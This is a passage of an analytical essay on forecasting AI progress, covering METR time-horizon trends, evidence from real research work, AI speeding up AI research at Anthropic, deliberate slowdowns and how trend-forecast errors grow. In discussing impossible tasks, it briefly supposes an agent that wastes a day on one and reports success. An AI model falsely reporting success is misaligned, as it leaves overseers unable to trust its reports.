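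METR's curve assumes that equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of that flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and December 2024, when o1 was released with a horizon of 40 minutes. Some of the fast growth since 2023 may therefore come from how human time relates to difficulty for AI. Outside the flat stretch the relationship was close to linear, but these data can't show whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, at 200 or 2,000 hours.

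There is also too little public data to explain the trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public data on 62 AI models up to August 2026 and found only seven with both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon, and none of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate. Very little public data therefore supports forecasts that derive future time horizons from compute, such as the estimate that a compute slowdown would delay one-month horizons until 2033.

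Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original and its revised tasks. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.6, so the revision could have stretched the scale considerably or hardly at all. Detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 such models. METR supplied 73% of all the quantitative results in Costa's collection, and because those results share tasks and methods, they can't confirm each other as results from separate organizations could.

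### Evidence from real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether someone did the work well. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

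OpenAI's November 2026 data come from real tasks that its researchers gave to agents. The October success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours on this work, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the success rates are estimates and METR's best result may come from another company's model. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the success rate, or delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

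A single time horizon for research also doesn't show the big differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. If the tasks were equally long and β were again 0.6, those success rates would correspond to time horizons that differ 16-fold.

METR's November update included some tasks that a program can't grade. Models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks and no scale of difficulty for them, so there is no doubling time to extrapolate.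 METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

### Naam's critique and the replies

The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measured trend greatly overstates the length of research tasks that AI can do in practice. He compares data on agents at work inside OpenAI and Google with the time horizons he would expect from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the expected horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, which implies expected horizons of roughly nine and six hours.

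Naam also compares the real horizons with those in the original *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario in which AI develops very quickly, and finds that the scenario's horizons are 111 and 114 times as long. He says the gap is growing because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam's critics have raised three objections. One is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. An engineer may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in a system the agent can't reach, or for an experiment that can't work. METR tries to remove such tasks. We can calculate from the same curve that even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls by a factor of 2.2. If 15% are impossible, the horizon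 falls by a factor of five, and if 20% are, the agent can't reach 80% at any length above zero. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling by only about a third when 15% of tasks are impossible.

So impossible tasks could explain a good part of a 33-fold gap at 80% success, but probably not most of the tenfold gap at 50%. Employers might also consider handling impossible requests part of the job. By that standard, it is fair to fail an agent that wastes a day on such a task and reports success, but one that quickly explains why it can't do the task has arguably done what a good employee would do.

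The second objection is that Naam's 33 and 41 use horizons converted from index scores, not METR's measurements of the same models, and small errors in an index score become large errors in the converted horizon. For the best model available on 1 September, his conversion gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's. METR's November update gives about the same length at only 50% success. If an 80% horizon is a fifth of a 50% horizon, METR's figure corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80%, which is 20 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 36 times Google's nine minutes. The choice of index can therefore account for much of Naam's largest ratios, but the gap is still more than tenfold with METR's figure.

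Anthropic might also be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has published less of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a year and a half on METR's fast trend, and Anthropic probably isn't that far ahead. Its lead also couldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's own models fall so far short of what their index scores suggest.

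The claim that the gap is growing quickly has weaker support. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. Even if real horizons had not grown at all, a trend that doubles every 3.6 months would have widened the gap by a factor of only 2.2 in four months. Slow progress on real work therefore can't fully explain a threefold increase, unless real horizons shrank. Part of the increase probably comes from the converted or forecast horizons growing faster than the ones METR measures.

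### A constant delay or slower growth

The gap between tests and real work could stay the same size or keep growing, and a ten-year forecast depends far more on this than on how large the gap is now.

If real horizons are always 33 times shorter than measured ones, they follow the same trend with a delay. The delay is a year and a half on the 3.6-month trend and about three years on the 7-month trend. A forecaster could correct for the gap by making every date later by that amount, so a prediction for 2036 would move to 2037 or 2039, depending on the trend.

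If horizons on real work grow more slowly, the error compounds. The table starts from Faisal's figure of 16 minutes at 80% success and extends it at three rates. The first row assumes a constant delay behind METR's latest trend. The 12-month rate is only an illustration.

| Doubling time on real work | 80% horizon after five years | 80% horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 14 work-years | 1.4 million work-years |
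| 7 months | 2.5 work-weeks | 19 work-years |
| 12 months | 8.5 hours | 7 work-weeks |

After ten years, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about ten million. A model that can reliably do only seven-week tasks could still change many jobs substantially, but people would have to set its goals and check its work every couple of months. The top row has the same problem as METR's trend, since nobody could say what a task that long would be.

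Some evidence favours a constant delay. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, with horizons at very different levels, although it measured these with tests too. OpenAI's data also show fast growth on the longer tasks. Between March and October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. With β at 0.6, the 50% horizon grew 3.4-fold in those seven months, doubling about every four months, nearly as fast as METR's. A flatter curve would give an even shorter doubling time.

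This is compatible with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly. Agents may have got much better at long tasks while still failing a similar share of short ones, some of which may be impossible. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar difference between accuracy and reliability in other work. The answer may therefore depend on the success rate a job needs. AI might follow the fast trend, with a delay, on work that someone can easily check, and improve more slowly on work that has to be right the first time.

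There are also reasons to expect the gap to widen as tasks get longer. Complete instructions are easy to write for half an hour of work but almost impossible to write for half a year of it. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured was mostly in programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that computers can't check. If so, as horizons on METR's tasks grow, they would apply to less of what people do in long projects.

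Four to seven months of data from one or two companies aren't enough to settle this, but another year might be. If the delay is constant, the gap at OpenAI should still be about 33-fold in November 2027. If measured horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months while real ones double once a year, the gap will be about 170-fold.

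## What could speed up or slow down the trend

The fifth premise of the argument from trends is that progress will not speed up or slow down for long enough to make the forecast wrong. AI models now do part of the research that produces better AI models, and this could make progress faster every year. But the recent speed-up may have come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which case it could soon end. Companies or governments may also decide to slow AI development.

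### How AI research could feed on itself

If better models get more research done, and more research produces better models, progress could keep speeding up. Whether it does depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed number of chips can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. A simple model is

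growth rate of S = k · R / Sᵝ

where k is a constant and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice as much effort to improve by another 10%.

When people do all the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, R would grow in proportion to S, and each doubling of S would take 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

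| β | First five doublings, in months | Improvement after three years | Improvement after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 68-fold | None that the equation can give |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 5-fold | 9-fold |

With β at 0.5, the doubling times shorten so quickly that S becomes infinite after 41 months. That can't happen, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow progress before then. With β at 1.5, progress continues but slows, even though AI does all the work.

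Nobody knows β well enough to say which row applies. When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, β is the logarithm of effort's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of quality's. Suppose research effort tripled every year before AI contributed much. If efficiency also tripled every year, as 80,000 Hours estimates, β is 1. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for the yearly growth factor in efficiency, which puts β between 1.6 and 0.6. These estimates are therefore compatible with both runaway growth (β below 1) and growth that fades (β above 1).

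The equation also leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the chips available for experiments. If AI did all the labour but the number of chips stayed the same, growth would accelerate only if β were below 0.55, instead of below 1. A growing supply of chips would help, but software can't speed up the construction of power plants and chip factories nearly as much as it can speed up research.

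People also still do the parts of the research that AI does badly. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. As long as people have to make those choices, R will grow more slowly than S.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this feedback has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks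 about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

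If METR's new trend of about 29 points a year continues, Anthropic's best model would score about 325 at the end of 2031, compared with about 260 at Epoch AI's long-run rate of 16.6 points a year. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that pattern. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart and finds that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. On this reading, progress still accelerates, but by less.

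METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

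Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and its reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Midway through the project, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

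METR's judgment is still better evidence than Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

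### What a doubling would require

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Doubling effective compute's usual pace of 12-fold a year would mean 144-fold growth (12²). If training compute still grows fourfold, efficiency must grow 36-fold instead of threefold, which is 3.3 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI's share is uncertain.

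Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. For progress to go two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they would need to keep getting faster to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that they would need to work about 10 times as fast, which is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

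That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in May and found it of little use as evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and people's poor judgment of how much AI helps them, which METR's older experiment with programmers had shown.

Tadepalli suggests that the same doubling in the pace of software progress could also come partly from more experiment compute, which Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers as they got faster. Under the 0.55 and 0.45 formula, the doubling takes a 3.5-fold speed-up in labour if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only a twofold speed-up if experiment compute has doubled relative to that path. In the second case, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's confidence about training compute may not settle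 this, since most research compute goes to other work.

The forecast after 2027 depends on what caused the acceleration. If it was AI labour, better models could sustain it. If much of it came from buying chips for experiments, it will slow when money or chips run short, even if models keep getting better at research.

### Less sign of a speed-up at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

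Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since AI may be doing much of the work that keeps progress on its usual path while better models get harder to produce. The article also connects AI's help to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence on the rate of progress because it included measurements and the interview, as far as the article shows, did not.

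OpenAI's figures are also evidence against a general doubling of progress. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), the company's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and each now produces far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should see a similar effect, because its models are not far behind.

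AI might speed up research even if the number of experiments stays flat, by helping researchers choose better experiments or waste fewer of them. A shortage of chips could also keep the number flat, however productive the researchers are. But if chips are the limit, more AI labour adds less than it otherwise would, which is the weakness in the feedback argument that Tadepalli's formula describes.

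### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Naam compared with real time horizons, appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading company month by month as its AI agents take over programming and then research, which leads to AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, also runs the AI Futures Model, a simulation that assigns probabilities to dates.

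The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI to write code. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute this would take. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute, including the extra growth from AI speeding up research, to find when it reaches the required level. Repeating this with different assumptions produces a range of dates. In the August 2026 version, a developer also has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software, which makes very sudden progress less likely.

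The original version estimated the required compute from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes the companies' programmers.

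Their simplest calculation uses only coding uplift and doesn't need the simulation. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting uplift. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest possible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If the doubling time is instead 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, starting from 2 gives November 2027.

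In August, the three forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All three forecasters used the same model, so their dates differ because of the assumptions they fed into it and how much they trusted each method.

In August, they also judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Over the 16 months since publication, that would put the world about two to five months behind the scenario. In November, after METR's study, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. Most of this swing probably comes from a change of measure, from the overall pace of progress to only how much AI speeds up AI research. Naam's comparison of time horizons on real work instead puts the world far behind the scenario.

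### A forecast with less than a 4% chance

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

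If METR is right, the AI Futures Model was probably too confident about how slowly AI would begin to speed up research, although even a well-calibrated model will sometimes give a 4% chance to things that happen. In August, the forecasters had found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue led to similar dates. But all three methods feed into the same simulation of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement did not rule out an error in that simulation.

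METR's estimate could also be wrong. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report a doubling if AI's contribution was at least 1.7-fold as if it was smaller. Someone who had thought a contribution that large was 4% likely should then raise that to about 29%, and still think METR's estimate was probably too high. Lifland and colleagues instead kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for their next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

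Someone who trusts METR much more than the model can reasonably treat METR's estimate as a fact, but it is odd for them to then rely on the same model for the new date. The model's makers also considered the futures that match the estimate very unlikely. Their simpler calculations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They describe their explanation of the August miss as highly preliminary, so the narrower range of dates doesn't mean that they understand the process better.

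### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase the amount 50-fold by raising that share to 50%, without buying any chips. After that, it can only double the amount again before it needs more compute. Scaling up reinforcement learning could therefore produce a few years of unusually fast progress that no developer can repeat.

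nostalgebraist argues that this may be what METR saw at Anthropic, whose index scores sped up about a year after OpenAI's. Nobody credited AI agents with the earlier speed-up, because agents weren't good enough yet. If they were now speeding up the whole field, OpenAI should have had a second speed-up, on top of its first, but its recent scores have risen at close to the long-run rate. Each company seems to have sped up once, which is what we would expect if Anthropic had simply scaled up reinforcement learning later.

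METR's account is partly compatible with this, since METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025 and AI became the main cause afterwards. The two accounts differ on why Anthropic's progress was still fast in October 2026, and most of the evidence for METR's answer is redacted.

The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* uses similar reasoning to predict that growth in time horizons will slow back to a seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Even then, models would keep their earlier gains. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, a lead of roughly two years.

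The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, but the prediction runs to the end of 2027. The same author guessed that AI would double the speed of companies' research in early 2028, once models had time horizons of about six months. If METR is right about Anthropic, the doubling happened more than a year early, when the best public models had time horizons of 27 hours.

### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

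Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen about twice as fast since April 2026 as it did before, if an unreleased model is counted. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't have directly caused the faster fall. This is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning explains everything. But a larger pretraining run could also have caused the change, and the faster rate is based on very few models.

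Another year of index scores should also help. If Anthropic's best model goes from 179 to about 194 by the end of 2027, its progress will have returned to roughly the old rate, as we would expect if the gains from reinforcement learning had run out. If it reaches 237, the rate will have doubled again, and feedback from AI research would be the natural explanation. A score near 208 would be much less informative, because the current rate could continue either with one lasting gain from reinforcement learning or with feedback that only just keeps up as ideas get harder to find. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a slowdown in scores might come from the tests rather than from slower progress in the models.

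More informative measures would be how much efficiency improves at a fixed amount of compute, separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and how many chips researchers have for experiments. If efficiency improved faster in both stages while compute for experiments followed its previous trend, AI labour would be the most likely cause. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.

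### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to change the trend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said the main reasons were to improve security for the model's weights and to improve alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

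Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run probably has only a tiny effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Model to estimate that they arrive a median of two to three days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research, so it can find improvements during the six weeks and then use them in the delayed run.

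Waiting before using a new model for AI research would have a larger effect. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. White-collar automation is delayed longer because it comes later, after more generations of models have each been held back before helping to build the next. These estimates come from the forecasting model that had recently failed to predict the speed-up at Anthropic, so the comparison between measures is more useful than the exact delays.

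Competition limits how much one company can slow the trend by itself. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leader stopped completely, a rival could reach the same level within months. A delay of several years would require most leading developers, including those in China, to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks making AI safe enough will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

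Most forecasters leave out decisions to slow development. Lifland and colleagues' August dates assumed that developers would go as fast as was technically feasible, and their November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. One reason is that researchers have years of data on compute and benchmarks but hardly any on coordinated pauses. Forecasts can also affect these decisions. If a frightening date persuades governments to act, their action may make the date wrong. A government deciding whether to act also needs to know what would happen if it didn't.

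A prediction of what will happen also has to account for the chance that developers slow down. Suppose an ability has an 80% chance of arriving by 2031 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance if most developers slow down for several years. The overall chance is then 65% if the chance of such a slowdown is 25%, and 50% if it is 50%. Over the next few months, including this possibility changes the forecast little, because developers have so far announced delays of only weeks. By 2031 or 2036, a long slowdown could delay new abilities as much as a shortage of chips or money could.

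## How forecast error grows over five and ten years

People who say they are confident in a trend may mean that a line fits the past data well, that they know the growth rate accurately, or that the forecast for 2031 will be about right. Only the last is confidence in the extrapolation. It is the probability that the outcome will fall within a stated range on a stated date, so it is undefined until the forecaster names both.

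A small error in the estimated growth rate can make a long-range forecast miss by a lot. ErnestScribbler found variation of up to 10% in METR's doubling time, which METR's latest figure puts at 3.6 months. If time horizons really took 10% longer than that to double, and the growth rate never changed, a forecast based on METR's figure would be about three times too high after five years and eight times too high after ten.

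### Trend forecasts for other technologies

Researchers have measured how large such errors usually are by using older data to forecast later years whose outcomes are already known. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their forecasting rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. The rate was about 44% for hard disks and 2% for milk.

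For each technology, they pretended to be at some date in the past, averaged the five most recent yearly changes, extended that average for up to 20 years and compared the result with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the number of years ahead, at close to the mathematically predicted rate, and longer records gave better forecasts. Beyond 11 years there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

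*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas on data from 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, but Moore's law was nearly as good. The paper also used Moore's law to forecast the cost of home solar electricity from data ending in 2009. The forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was therefore a factor of 2 in either direction after 11 years and a factor of about 5 after 21.

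These results probably make trend forecasting look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, among them nuclear power, which became more expensive. In 1956, when the first commercial nuclear plant opened, a forecaster could not have known that nuclear power would belong in that group. People forecast AI now because it has improved so quickly, so the same kind of selection may affect their forecasts.

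### Where the error comes from

Farmer and Lafond treat progress as a *random walk with drift*. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost, or of any other quantity that grows or shrinks by percentages. Each year it changes by

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + n

where μ is the drift, the same every year, and n is a random shock with a typical size of K. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. After a year of unusually fast progress, the next year starts from the better level, and nothing pulls the technology back to its old line.

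Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks t years ahead. Part of the error comes from the shocks of the next t years. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the total shock typically grows more slowly than t. Its variance, the average squared error, does grow in proportion to t, from K² for one year to tK² for t years.

The other part comes from misjudging the drift. The forecaster estimates it by averaging the m past changes, each of which contained a shock of its own, so the average has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster then repeats the same mistake in every year of the forecast. After t years the mistake is t times as large, and its variance is t²K²/m. Past shocks and future shocks are independent, so we can add the two parts:

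error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

The table shows the results for six yearly changes, which require seven yearly measurements. The typical error is the square root of the variance, and about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within that distance of the forecast.

| Years ahead | Future shocks (t) | Misjudged drift (t²/6) | Typical error on a log scale, compared with one year | The same error if the one-year error is a factor of 2 |
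|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 27 |

If the error is 2.8 times as large on a log scale, a factor of 2 becomes 2^2.8, or about 7. The outcome could typically be about seven times the forecast or one seventh of it, so the top of the range is almost 50 times the bottom. At ten years, the top is more than 700 times the bottom.

Misjudged drift accounts for the larger part of the error once the forecast covers more years than the record. With an endless record, a one-year error factor of 2 would grow to only 9 after ten years, instead of 27. Misjudged drift affects ten-year AI forecasts more than most forecasts because the trends they extend are often only a few years old.

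In Farmer and Lafond's tests, squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. They attribute the difference to shocks that come in runs, with good years tending to follow good years, so the shocks cancel out less. With the correction that best fit their data, a one-year error of a factor of 2 grows to a factor of about 12 after five years and about 80 after ten.

The factor of 2 is only an illustration, but a reasonable one for time horizons. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and they fitted two curves to this relationship. For something that doubles every seven months, the curves give yearly shocks of a factor of 1.8 and 2.5. This goes beyond their data, since even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, took about ten months to halve in cost, and a time horizon isn't a cost.

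Forecast errors look less alarming when expressed as time. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, a sevenfold error equals 20 months of growth, and a 27-fold error equals a little under three years. Under the uncorrected formula, a milestone forecast for 2031 would therefore typically arrive up to 20 months early or late.

### How the March 2025 trend has done

In March 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, and METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. On that trend, the horizon would be about 7 hours by November 2026, 20 months later. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, 3.7 times as long. On the old trend, models would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027.

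A miss of this size is consistent with the formula. With six yearly changes and a one-year error of a factor of 2, the typical error after 20 months is a factor of about 2.6, and a miss by a factor of 3.7 or more, in either direction, should happen about one time in six. We would need several such tests to show whether the method works for AI.

METR also changed its tasks in between, so the forecast and the latest result aren't fully comparable. If the November tasks inflated the result by 55%, as the January revision did for GPT-5, the comparable figure would be 17 hours, still more than twice the forecast. But if the newer tasks are harder for their length than the old ones, the comparable figure would be more than 3.7 times the forecast.

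Forecasters in March 2025 could also have chosen another growth rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, based on six data points. Extending those rates gives a range of 16 to 100 hours, which includes the result. It was hard to know whether to trust six points over a record going back to 2019. Cotra still faced this choice in January 2026 and forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20. The error formula doesn't help with this choice because it assumes there is one growth rate to estimate.

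### Different curves through the same data

The table below shows three invented curves for the time horizon. All rise from 3.2 minutes in November 2023 to 27 hours in November 2026. The left curve levels off towards a ceiling of 200 hours. The middle curve doubles every four months throughout. The right curve's doubling time shortens gradually, from 4.3 months in 2023 to 3.2 months in 2031.

| November | Levelling off | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
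|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 2024 | 26 minutes | 25 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 2025 | 3.6 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 2027 | 113 hours | 216 hours | 255 hours |
| 2031 | 200 hours | 885,000 hours | 4.7 million hours |

Up to 2026 the curves never differ by more than about 20%, and METR's measurements are much too rough to distinguish them. In a note on the method's limits, METR gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger task set of METR (2026), *Time Horizon 1.1*, lowered the top of that interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which is still a far larger margin than the 20% between the curves.

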